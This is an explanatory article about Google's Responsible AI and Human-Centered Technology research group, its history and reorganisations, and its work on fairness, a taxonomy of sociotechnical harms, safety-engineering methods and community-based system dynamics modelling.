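# Research on fairness and sociotechnical harms by Google's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology group

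## What was the group, and what did it set out to study?

The Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology group (RAI-HCT) was a set of research teams inside Google Research. The engineer Marian Croak created the group in February 2021 and led it. Its staff published on the fairness of machine-learning systems, the social settings in which people build and use them, and the harms that follow. Google Research's *Responsible AI*, the group's page, describes its mission as developing methods, technologies and best practices for building AI systems responsibly.

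### Fairness and the sociotechnical view

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when automated systems treat people or groups unjustly, and how to measure and reduce this. A researcher might ask whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, or whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents. These questions have numerical answers once someone has chosen a measure, but people disagree about which measure to use because they disagree about what equal treatment requires.

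A sociotechnical view of AI covers the model, the people who build and use the system, those who live with its decisions, and the institutions around them. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict who will repay. The bank has repayment records only for the applicants it lent to. If its loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one neighbourhood, the model has few loans from there to learn from, and a few defaults can lead it to rate the whole area a bad risk. The bank then tests the model on past loans that it kept out of training, and the model scores well. But the test leaves out the reliable applicants whom the bank refused, so finding the harm requires knowing how the bank used to lend.

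Experiments also give reason to distrust a good test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which Google Research features on the group's page, examines training procedures that can produce many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. The researchers showed that these models, which developers tend to treat as interchangeable, can behave very differently in use. They found the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, medical genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. They distinguish it from the better-known failure that occurs when the data in use differ in structure from the training data. Underspecification matters for fairness because two models with the same score could treat the same group of people differently, and a developer would have no reason to choose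 between them based on the score.

Alex Hanna and colleagues went further in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), also among the papers that Google Research features. Fairness researchers usually treat race as a fixed attribute of a person. Hanna and colleagues hold that race is a product of history and institutions, and that treating it as a fixed attribute can make the structural sources of unfairness look smaller than they are. They leave room for group labels, which engineers may consider necessary for comparing outcomes between groups. They ask researchers to think carefully about how they define and record race, to study the social processes that produce racial inequality, and to consider the perspectives of the people most affected.

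### The founding of the group

The new group grew out of a crisis among the Google researchers already working on these questions. Timnit Gebru, known for showing that facial recognition works better on White people than on Black people, led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In early December 2020, Gebru said Google had fired her by email. Google said it had accepted her resignation after a conflict over a research paper critical of its technology. Executives wanted her to retract the paper or publish it without the names of its Google authors. Two weeks later, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands for new policies and new leadership. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of its corporate network, as a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2021) recounted.

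On 18 February 2021 Google announced that Croak had created and would lead a centre of expertise on responsible AI within Google Research. Gebru was already gone. Mitchell was still locked out, and Bloomberg's story that day did not yet report her departure. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google had dismissed both women.

Much of the centre consisted of existing teams under a new head. A person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg that Croak took over the Ethical AI team, other staff who worked on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and engineers working on fairness products. She reported to Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI. Megan Kacholia, whom employees had criticised for dismissing Gebru, no longer oversaw these researchers.

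The group also inherited part of its agenda. Of the nine papers that Google Research features on the group's page, four date from 2019 or 2020, before the centre existed. Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote one of them, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which lays out a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it. Auditors work throughout development, produce documents at each stage, and judge decisions against the organisation's stated values. The group continued to present this work as its own after Gebru and Mitchell left.

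Croak came to the job from engineering, with more than 200 patents, many in internet telephony. She had spent six years at Google on work such as keeping its sites reliable and bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railways. Her dissertation, though, was about social factors that influence bias between groups. In an interview, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), she described a young field whose members could not agree on basic terms. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She wanted researchers to argue more diplomatically, and recalled that hostile engineering camps had eventually worked together on internet calls.

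That diagnosis fits the dispute over definitions better than the dispute over Gebru. The quarrel about her paper concerned how far a company's researchers may publish criticism of the company's technology, and researchers can disagree about that even if they agree on every definition. Croak told Hejazi Moghadam that the research had to reach the outside world, but she did not say who would decide in a case like Gebru's.

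### Research and governance

RAI-HCT is easy to confuse with Responsible Innovation, a separate team under Jen Gennai. Croak's staff did research and wrote open-source tools, while Gennai's staff set company policy and assessed projects against the AI Principles, Google's published ethical charter. In March 2022 the two teams together had more than 200 people worldwide, according to *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022). That figure is too high for RAI-HCT alone because it includes Gennai's staff.

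A Google Translate dataset shows the division of labour. Translate researchers built it to study gender bias. Gennai's team reviewed it against the AI Principles and recommended that the researchers publish a data card, a structured summary of how a dataset was made and tested. The format came from Croak's team, and one of her designers helped produce the card. Croak told Jana that her own team also measured how far product teams had adopted such practices.

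Responsible Innovation was part of the compliance office in Google's global affairs division, outside Google Research. It conducted more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to the news site OODA Loop's summary of reporting by WIRED. Google did not describe Croak's researchers as having a comparable gatekeeping role. Their influence on a product depended more on whether its developers used their methods. At a company event covered in Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsible AI*, Croak said she hoped to have responsible AI "baked into the system", meaning the company's technical infrastructure.

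### The teams and their remits

Google Research lists eight areas of work for the group: fairness, safety, responsible data, interpretability, basic machine-learning research, research with communities, human-computer interaction and applications for social good. One featured paper studies neural networks that an attacker can fool by slightly altering an input. It finds that a network's stated confidence tends to be wrong on the inputs that are easiest to attack, and uses this to improve the confidence estimates. Another, *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP: The Case of India* (2022), argues that research on bias in language models has concentrated on Western social divisions. It presents tests for India, where region and religion are among the divisions that matter, and finds stereotypes about both in text collections and in models.

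Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC) was the team most directly concerned with the sociotechnical view. Its members came from computer science, social science, digital media and urban science, and included Renee Shelby, who led work on a taxonomy of harms. Wilcox (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, divides the team's research into two themes. The first was culture and communities. TASC treated communities as experts on their own circumstances and studied topics such as attitudes to AI in the global south and harms to people with queer and non-binary identities. The second theme was the practice of development, from how datasets are documented to the treatment of raters, the people who label data or judge a model's output.

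Raters disagree, often for reasons connected with who they are. If a developer uses the majority label for whether a comment is offensive, a minority group's view can be lost before training starts. Wilcox reports that TASC developed methods to account for rater disagreement and diversity. With CrowdWorkSheets, a framework among the group's featured papers, dataset developers record how they framed the task and chose the annotators, which platform they used and what conditions it offered. TASC also planned to extend its earlier research on language models and disability to other marginalised communities, and to image and video models. Its concern was representational harm, which a system causes by how it portrays, stereotypes or erases a group.

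The Impact Lab's task was to examine the socioeconomic and human rights effects of AI, starting from international standards such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' principles on how businesses should respect those rights. Smith-Loud (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, names six members, a small staff for work that also included supporting the testing of generative models and Google's 1,000 Languages Initiative. The lab worked with outside experts through its Equitable AI Research Roundtable. One of its warnings applies to the bank in the example above. Smith-Loud argues that when developers use a postcode, or a category such as race or gender, as a stand-in for individual circumstances, they treat very different people as alike, and the resulting model can perpetuate false profiles of a whole population.

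Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions (SCOUTS) dealt with tools for understanding societal context, meaning the social, cultural, historical, political and economic circumstances in which people build and use a system. *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (20 July 2023) covers this subject. It is one of nine posts from March 2023 to January 2024 collected in Google Research's *RAI-HCT Highlights*. The other posts cover teams including PAIR, AI for Social Good, Perception Fairness, Context in AI Research and User Experience.

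### The reorganisations of 2024 and 2026

RAI-HCT did not move in the first large reorganization, in April 2023, when Google merged Brain, a research team in Google Research, with the London laboratory DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that James Manyika was taking over Google Research, which would keep working on responsible AI.

Google split up the governance team first. In early 2024, Gennai left her role and Google moved 90% of Responsible Innovation to its trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

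In April 2024, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models. His message, published as *Building for our AI future*, does not mention RAI-HCT or Croak and lists no teams. Google Research kept a mandate that included "applied science and society". RAI-HCT was the responsible-AI organisation in Google Research, so the order very probably applied to it, but the message does not make clear whether TASC, SCOUTS and the Impact Lab all moved, or whether any were split up.

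On 5 August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily management of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Pichai and Hassabis (2026). Dean, to whom Croak had reported in 2021, left to start a company. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google.

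Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, would move to global affairs, which runs lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that Google planned the move for early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

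Google's own reasoning gives some support to the staff's worry about access. Pichai had justified the 2024 move by citing the value of working close to the model builders, and the 2026 move gave up some of that closeness to bring the responsibility teams closer together. A change in reporting lines cannot show whether the unit's judgements became less independent, which is a separate question from access.

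Shopifreaks describes staff in this unit who test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and study the psychological effects of chatbots on users. These subjects differ substantially from the fairness and community research of 2021 to 2023, so the unit cannot safely be assumed to be RAI-HCT under a new name. Some of Croak's former researchers may work there, given the 2024 transfer, but the newsletter's summary does not connect the unit to RAI-HCT.

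Croak's position is just as uncertain. An undated Google profile, *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, lists her as head of the group. It mentions honours she received in 2022 and links to a review of that year's work, so it probably dates from 2023 or later. It does not show whether she held the post after the move to DeepMind, or whether the post still exists.

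## How did Shelby and colleagues classify harms?

Croak's complaint that the field lacked agreed terms also applied to "harm". Some researchers wrote about unfair allocation, others about online abuse or misinformation, and they often used different words for similar harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) tried to give developers a single classification in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, and the others at McGill University and the Australian National University. They released the paper in October 2022 and published it at an AI ethics conference in August 2023.

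Shelby and colleagues define a sociotechnical harm as an adverse lived experience that results from a system's deployment and operation in the world. Technical components and social power produce the harm together. Under this definition, a skewed loan model causes harm only once a bank uses it and denies loans to people who could have repaid them.

Narrower classifications already covered single areas, such as online abuse, or single types of model, such as image captioning. A list for one type of model suits the engineers who build it, but a search engine or a social network runs many models at once. Lists of technical failures help auditors find what went wrong, but are often of little use in anticipating who will be harmed.

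### The scoping review

Shelby and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have written on a broad subject. They began in February 2022 by searching a computing research index run by the ACM, a professional society, for eight phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". They found 118 papers, or 85 after removing duplicates. They then followed references, searched the output of campaign groups and professional bodies, and drew on their own contacts, which added 125 sources. They excluded 38 and kept 172.

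Two researchers independently read every text in full. They recorded each text's year, venue and description of harm in a spreadsheet, and gave each new kind of harm a code, or short label. They stopped looking for sources when further reading produced no new themes.

The team then turned the codes into themes. They merged codes with the same meaning, such as "physical injury" and "physical harm", and grouped the rest by context. For example, they put stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent under a provisional theme of hate, harassment and violence. If one term dominated a group, they used it as the group's name. The researchers went through this process three times and discussed their disagreements. They used reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers acknowledge that their own standpoints influence the result.

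Shelby and colleagues took three of their five classes from earlier work: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm. They report strong agreement on these terms in the literature. But their search phrases included "representational harm" and "allocative harm", so the search was more likely to find papers that already used those two terms.

Shelby and colleagues developed the other two classes, interpersonal and social system harm, while grouping the codes. These classes are much broader than the three established ones, which began with 14, 11 and 10 codes. Interpersonal harm began with 66 and social system harm with 68. The researchers wanted few enough classes that a practitioner who knew little about harms could use them. As a result, two classes hold about four fifths of the codes and group very different injuries together.

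### The five classes

**Representational harms** occur when a system reinforces beliefs that place some social groups below others. The authors took the six sub-types from an existing classification for image tagging:

- *Stereotyping*: the outputs repeat beliefs about what members of a group are like. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned disproportionately many pictures of Black women.
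- *Demeaning*: the system presents a group as having lower status. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements mentioning arrest.
- *Erasing*: a group's people or culture are systematically missing, as when a search for lesbian weddings shows straight ones.
- *Alienating*: the system ignores how group membership matters to what a picture shows. The authors found no other work in their corpus that described this sub-type.
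- *Denying self-identification*: the system assigns people to a group without their knowledge or consent.
- *Reifying essentialist categories*: the system treats a social category as a fixed fact of nature, for example by inferring gender from the shape of a face.

**Allocative harms** occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups. *Opportunity loss* occurs, for example, when an advertiser targets housing advertisements by race and some people never see them. *Economic loss* is directly financial, as when a video platform's software misreads words in the titles of queer creators' videos and cuts off their advertising income.

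**Quality-of-service harms** occur when a system works worse for people because of their identity. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. A speaker may feel frustrated and excluded while using the product (*alienation*), have to change how she talks (*increased labour*), or get less from it or nothing (*service or benefit loss*).

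**Interpersonal harms** occur when a system damages relations between people or communities. *Loss of agency or control* covers profiling that people cannot contest. *Technology-facilitated violence* includes a man tracking his former partner through her car's app. *Diminished health and well-being* ranges from collisions to the distress of a woman who keeps seeing maternity ads after a miscarriage. *Privacy violation* includes a case where a shop's analytics correctly inferred a woman's pregnancy, which her father did not know about.

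**Social system harms** are large-scale effects, which people often feel only indirectly. *Information harms* include false or misleading claims and true information that someone spreads to cause harm. *Cultural harms* damage a community's values, property or means of communication. *Political and civic harms* include election interference and wrongful arrest. *Macro socio-economic harms* include labour exploitation and technological unemployment. *Environmental harms* include damage from mining, energy use and waste.

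### One campaign in all five classes

Suppose an advertising agency asks an image generator for pictures of families buying their first home, to use in a bank's mortgage campaign. Nearly every picture shows a white couple with two children. The pictures stereotype homebuyers and erase other families, which is representational harm. The agency also stops paying an illustrator whose style the generator can imitate, and her economic loss is an allocative harm.

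A designer at the agency then asks for a picture of a wedding in her own community's dress and gets garbled clothing. She spends an hour rewording her request, while colleagues get usable pictures at the first attempt. This increased labour is a quality-of-service harm. One generated face closely matches a real woman whose holiday photographs were in the training data, which violates her privacy and is an interpersonal harm. If most agencies use the same few generators, the result is social system harms, such as billboards across the country showing the same kind of family and illustrators losing work as a profession.

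The classes overlap throughout this example. One illustrator's lost fee is an allocative harm, while the decline of her profession is a social system harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* cites the same paper on language model risks for both. Alienation appears under two classes, depending on whether someone feels excluded by how a system portrays a group or by how poorly it performs in use. The authors coded more than one type of harm in about 80% of their sources, and they advise users to consider the classes together. An agency that added up the harms in each class could count the same injury twice.

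### From harms to hazards

The agency can use the classification to decide what kinds of injury to look for, but not to work out how its own product might cause them. Rismani, Shelby and others examined two established safety engineering methods for finding those causes. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system or process into parts and consider how each could fail. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they examine how people and machines control one another, because harm can arise from their interaction even when no single part breaks.

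For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they managed social and ethical risks. The practitioners had no common definition of such risks. A product manager said that sociologists thought about harm while engineers thought about failure. Product teams earned credit for launching products, some ethics reviews were optional, and nobody was clearly responsible for certain components. The researchers concluded that the two safety engineering methods they studied could give this work a suitable structure, but that companies would struggle to fit them into fast development. This conclusion was based on first impressions, since participants heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre or a surgical technique as the example, and discussed it for about ten minutes.

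A trial followed. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to an image generator for professional artists. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries, using the harm taxonomy to start a discussion, and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models or managed their release. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists. For the training data, STPA went as follows:

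1. **Name the losses and hazards.** From what artists and developers valued, the researchers listed six possible losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to such a loss. They named three: a dataset with poor pairs of text and image, one with harmful content, and one that lacks diversity.
2. **Draw the control structure.** In their model, a responsible-AI team sets requirements for a product team. The product team designs filters and chooses their thresholds, and an automated filter processes the data. The diagram had six control actions, and the researchers analysed four.
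3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** For each action, they asked what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it wrongly or took it at the wrong time. They found 22 unsafe actions and linked each to at least one hazard. If the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late, for example, all three hazards can follow.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** An analyst looks for causes such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the process. The requirements might arrive late because nobody told the responsible-AI team when filtering would start.

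FMEA starts from the individual filtering steps. The analyst scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

A failure with scores of 8, 5 and 7 would get 280 out of a possible 1,000, and the team would deal with the failures with the highest numbers first. The researchers found 22 failure modes in the six filtering steps, and 12 of these had clear social or ethical implications. In one, the filter that removes text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the generator might fail to interpret the words that artists from those groups use. The researchers knew of no earlier public discussion of this problem.

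Both methods found the language problem, but only STPA found the late requirements. Testing the finished model would not identify those requirements as the cause. The trial does not establish that either method reduces harm. Rismani and colleagues present it as an illustration and did not complete a full analysis. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, and none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) later adapted STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI that accounts for opaque models, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs.

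### What researchers measure

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined whether a company could use published measures to detect a hazard it had identified. They searched computing research, mainly from 2017 to 2023, for measures of eleven ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and dignity. They read 593 papers in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures.

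They linked each measure to a component of the system, an attribute of that component, a hazard and a harm. In a lending system, the component might be the output, the attribute the distribution of approvals, and the measure a comparison of approval rates between groups. A large gap signals the hazard that one group receives fewer loans, which could cause allocative harm.

Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles together accounted for about a tenth. Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Across all principles, 57.3% of measures assessed the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, and 16.2% the data. These shares overlap because one measure can assess several components.

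| Class of harm | Measures | Share of 791 | Most measured component (share of class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% | Interaction between user and output (49.4%) |
| Social system | 205 | 25.9% | Model (52.2%) |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% | Model (83.8%) |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% | Model (79.8%) |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 6.7% | Model or output (90.6%) |

Interpersonal and social system harms come first in this table, but their measures cover only part of each class. Many of the interpersonal measures test whether an attacker could identify people from a dataset or extract private information from a model. Others record how often users follow a system's suggestions, or how much offensive text it produces. None concerns technology-facilitated violence. Of the 205 social system measures, 139 come from research on transparency and test, for example, whether users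 understand a model or whether an explanation of its decisions is accurate. The rest include measures of energy use and emissions. No measure in the class addresses cultural, political or socio-economic harm.

Fairness research supplies 351 of the 355 measures for the three established classes. Measures of representational harm count how often groups appear in training images or test a model's internal associations for stereotypes. None of these measures covers how users interact with outputs, although the taxonomy defines harm as something people experience. Allocative measures mostly compare how benefits or errors are distributed across groups, though a few use people's judgments of whether a decision seemed fair. Quality-of-service measures compare accuracy between groups or test whether recommendations suit some users less well.

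Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. Only 26.9% of measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set a threshold. Apart from some work on energy and emissions, the papers did not explain how to monitor a system over time. A good score on most of these measures is therefore weak evidence that people are safe from harm.

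The study counts measures that researchers have published, and companies may use others. Sorting the measures by harm also depends on judgement, because the same gap in error rates can indicate any of three classes of harm. The team followed the original paper's description. Google funded the work, and two of its five authors were at Google Research.

### A test on disability research

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), a group at the University of Maryland, independently applied the taxonomy in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. They reviewed 76 publications, mostly from 2019 to 2023, and identified 175 instances of harm, which they grouped into 48 patterns. They found examples for every sub-category except environmental harm. Interpersonal harms were the most common class, with 61 instances, while allocative harms made up 10%. The researchers warn against reading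 these figures as real-world frequencies, because they chose venues that focus on individual users' experiences.

The examples apply the categories to material that Shelby and colleagues had not selected for this purpose. Face-recognition software failed to recognise a wheelchair user but recognised her cat. Automatic captions replaced a joke with the word "joke" in brackets, so Deaf viewers could not share it with their hearing friends. But the Maryland researchers sorted what they read using the taxonomy's own labels, so finding nearly all the sub-categories shows that the labels are usable. Discovering the same categories without the labels would have been a stronger result.

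They also had to change the scheme. They merged increased labour with service or benefit loss, because the two were hard to separate for disabled users, and they added three patterns:

- Users with sensory disabilities may be unable to check a system's output. A blind person often cannot tell whether an image description is right.
- Institutions may adopt assistive technology too early and weaken existing support, for example by replacing sign language interpreters with poor automatic translation.
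- Systems may legitimise the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a defect in the person.

How to classify a harm remained uncertain. Wang and colleagues list the inability to check outputs as a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but as an interpersonal harm in their results. Shelby and colleagues and the Maryland group both quote the same person, who was frustrated that image-description apps got their identity wrong and recognised only two genders. Shelby and colleagues classify the remark as denying self-identification, and the Maryland group classifies it as erasure. Two teams can therefore agree that a harm occurred and still produce different counts by sub-type.

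### Objections and answers

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that any taxonomy can lead people to act on some issues over others. Theirs can make a company less dependent on what people in a meeting think of, but it can also keep those people from imagining other harms. They ask users to keep thinking about harms outside the list but offer no procedure for doing so, though the three additions from disability research show that a team focused on a particular community can find such harms.

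A related weakness is that their corpus consists mainly of English-language academic work on computing. They say it leaves out community advocacy and favours Western perspectives, and they call for more research directed by communities themselves. The disability review does little to correct the imbalance, because 72 of its 76 publications also came from ACM venues.

The taxonomy also doesn't give the probability or severity of a harm. It includes both insulting search results and wrongful arrests, without indicating which a company should deal with first. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* warns against using the taxonomy alone to quantify how much harm a system may do. Analysts can use FMEA to add scores for severity and likelihood, but those scores are only as good as the evidence behind them, which is hard to get because few measures track harm.

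Johnson (2023) makes a broader criticism in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, questioning the aim of reducing harms at all. He wrote three months after the taxonomy first appeared but does not mention it or its authors. He mainly criticizes research that tries to make algorithms fair by removing bias. He compares reducing harms one at a time to whac-a-mole, because the conditions that produce them remain.

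One of Johnson's examples is exam-monitoring software at the University of Southern California, which made more errors with dark-skinned students. The fault could lie in the training data, in the assumption that every student has a quiet room, in professors who trusted the software, or in a university that relied on large classes and few staff. Johnson argues that the explanation chosen determines who has a claim to fix the problem, and that no single company or institution can solve it.

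Shelby and colleagues accept much of this. They write that remedying sociotechnical harms takes social and cultural change as well as technical fixes. STPA, too, can locate a fault in an organisation as well as in a model. But Shelby and colleagues designed the taxonomy for practitioners, many of whom work inside companies, and they decline to prescribe how to control the harms it lists. The interviews with practitioners support Johnson's doubts about leaving the matter to companies. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that staff who assessed a system sometimes lacked the authority to act on their findings, and that product teams could resist changes because they wanted to launch.

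## How did the group draw on the knowledge of affected communities?

The disability review found new patterns of harm by focusing on one community. Several RAI-HCT teams tried to bring similar knowledge into AI development by working with the people a system affects, or with experts who represent them. Donald Martin Jr., the head of SCOUTS, made the most detailed case for this approach.

In *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, Martin (2023) argues that developers tend to have a shallow, numerical understanding of a problem, while the people who live with it have deep knowledge that is hard to turn into data. Martin calls this gap the "problem understanding chasm". It does the most damage at the start of a project, because the developers' first account of the problem shapes their later choice of data and model.

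### A model of societal context

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, describe what developers tend to leave out. They treat society as a complex adaptive system, whose parts react and adapt to one another, so that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts alone. Their model has three elements:

- **Agents** are people and institutions, such as patients, doctors and hospitals.
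- **Precepts** are the beliefs, values, biases and assumptions that drive and limit what agents do.
- **Artifacts** are the results of agents' behaviour, including data, laws, technologies and social problems.

Agents act on their precepts and produce artifacts, which in turn influence the precepts of everyone exposed to them. For example, a machine-learning system is an artifact of its designers' beliefs, and once in use it can change what other people believe.

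Martin and colleagues identify four kinds of precept: people's perceived needs, their perceived problems, their goals and strategies, and their causal theories. A causal theory is someone's account of what leads to a problem. Every causal theory is incomplete, because nobody sees the whole system and people are poor at keeping track of feedback and delays. Product teams seldom write their causal theories down, so nobody can check them. To address this, Martin and colleagues propose that developers, users and people affected indirectly state their theories openly and combine them.

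### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Martin's main example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed it in a 2019 study in *Science*. The error arose as follows:

1. **The goal.** Health systems wanted to improve care for patients with complex needs and reduce overall costs. Their special programmes had limited places.
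2. **The proxy.** The designers used spending on health care as a proxy, or stand-in, for medical need.
3. **The causal theory.** This choice assumed that sicker patients spend more, whatever their background.
4. **The missing facts.** Black patients had poorer access to care, so they tended to spend less than equally sick white patients.
5. **The result.** The algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than their illnesses warranted, and fewer of them qualified for extra help.

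Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other lives far from a clinic and costs $5,000. A model that uses cost to judge need will rank the first patient as needier, even if it predicts both amounts perfectly. The real algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so comparing its accuracy between the two groups would not have exposed the problem.

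Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that the result might not apply elsewhere, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

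Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues argue in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) that the designers would probably have avoided the error if African Americans with experience of US health care had helped to define the problem. This is plausible, since many patients know from experience that people without good access to care spend less on it. But nobody tested the claim, and Obermeyer's team found the bias by analysing data.

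Statistical tools can also help identify less biased targets for prediction. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets in a sample of 1,024 patients, and its tool identified the least biased of the three. But the tool can only compare targets that someone has already recorded, and patients could suggest others.

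### How to read a causal loop diagram

SCOUTS's main participatory method was community-based system dynamics. Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s to study supply chains and later applied it to cities. Critics objected that his urban model reflected his own assumptions and neglected those of city residents. This criticism encouraged others to build models with the people concerned. In the community-based version, participants learn to make the models themselves. Martin reports that community groups began drawing diagrams within two hours.

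A causal loop diagram shows how people think the parts of a problem affect one another. It uses a few symbols:

- An arrow with a plus sign means that the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal. More repayments raise a borrower's credit score.
- An arrow with a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. More defaults lower the score.
- Two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay.
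- "R" marks a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change, and "B" marks a balancing loop, which counteracts it. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing.

In the lending diagram that Martin and colleagues use, a group that repays its loans gets better credit scores, more loans and more chances to repay. This loop is reinforcing, so a group that starts with defaults gets fewer loans and fewer chances to rebuild its scores.

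Modellers can turn the diagram into equations and simulate it. They treat anything that accumulates as a stock, and anything that adds to it or drains it as a flow. If O is the number of borrowers, r the number of people receiving loans each year, p the number paying them off and f the number defaulting, then:

O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) ds

The modeller also has to define each flow. In the lending model, the number of people who pay off their loans each year is p = O × x / y, where O is the number of borrowers, x the probability of repayment and y the average loan term in years. With 1,000 borrowers, a repayment probability of 0.9 and a five-year term, 180 people pay off their loans each year. When no data exist for a quantity, modellers can use stakeholders' estimates and test how much the results depend on them, rather than leave the quantity out, which would amount to assuming that it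 has no effect.

### The Data 4 Black Lives model

In *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023), Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues used this method to study algorithms that help diagnose disease. The work grew out of a workshop at a 2019 Data for Black Lives conference. Three organisers held four monthly video calls between September 2019 and January 2020, before RAI-HCT existed. Eight other people took part, with two to six on each call. They worked in fields such as public health, education and environmental justice.

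The organisers began with the accuracy of the algorithm. An early version of the model prompted the question "Where are the people?", and participants changed the main outcome to the share of people with a disease who receive effective treatment. Participants also argued from their own experience that people remember bad events longer than good ones, so in the model people take twice as long to forget a death as a successful treatment.

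Trust in medical care connects most parts of the diagram. People who trust doctors are more likely to seek screening and treatment, and successful treatment increases trust, so this loop is reinforcing. But more screening also means more missed diagnoses, some of which lead to deaths that reduce trust and discourage screening. That loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.

Screening also supplies training data. More data make the algorithm more accurate, which reduces missed diagnoses and deaths, raises trust and brings in more people for screening. A group with good reasons to distrust medicine supplies less data, so the algorithm may serve it worse. In the model, Black Americans start with lower trust and more memories of deaths, to reflect abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

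Kuhlberg and colleagues simulated 20 years and introduced each policy in year five:

- **More screening.** A 15% increase in the screening rate raised the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2%. Access to treatment had not improved, and some of the newly screened people received a wrong negative result.
- **Publicity for successful treatment.** This had a similar effect on treatment over 20 years but increased trust much more. After another 20 years, 5% more Black Americans received treatment.
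- **More training data.** Treatment rates improved, but less so when developers decided separately for each group when to stop collecting data.

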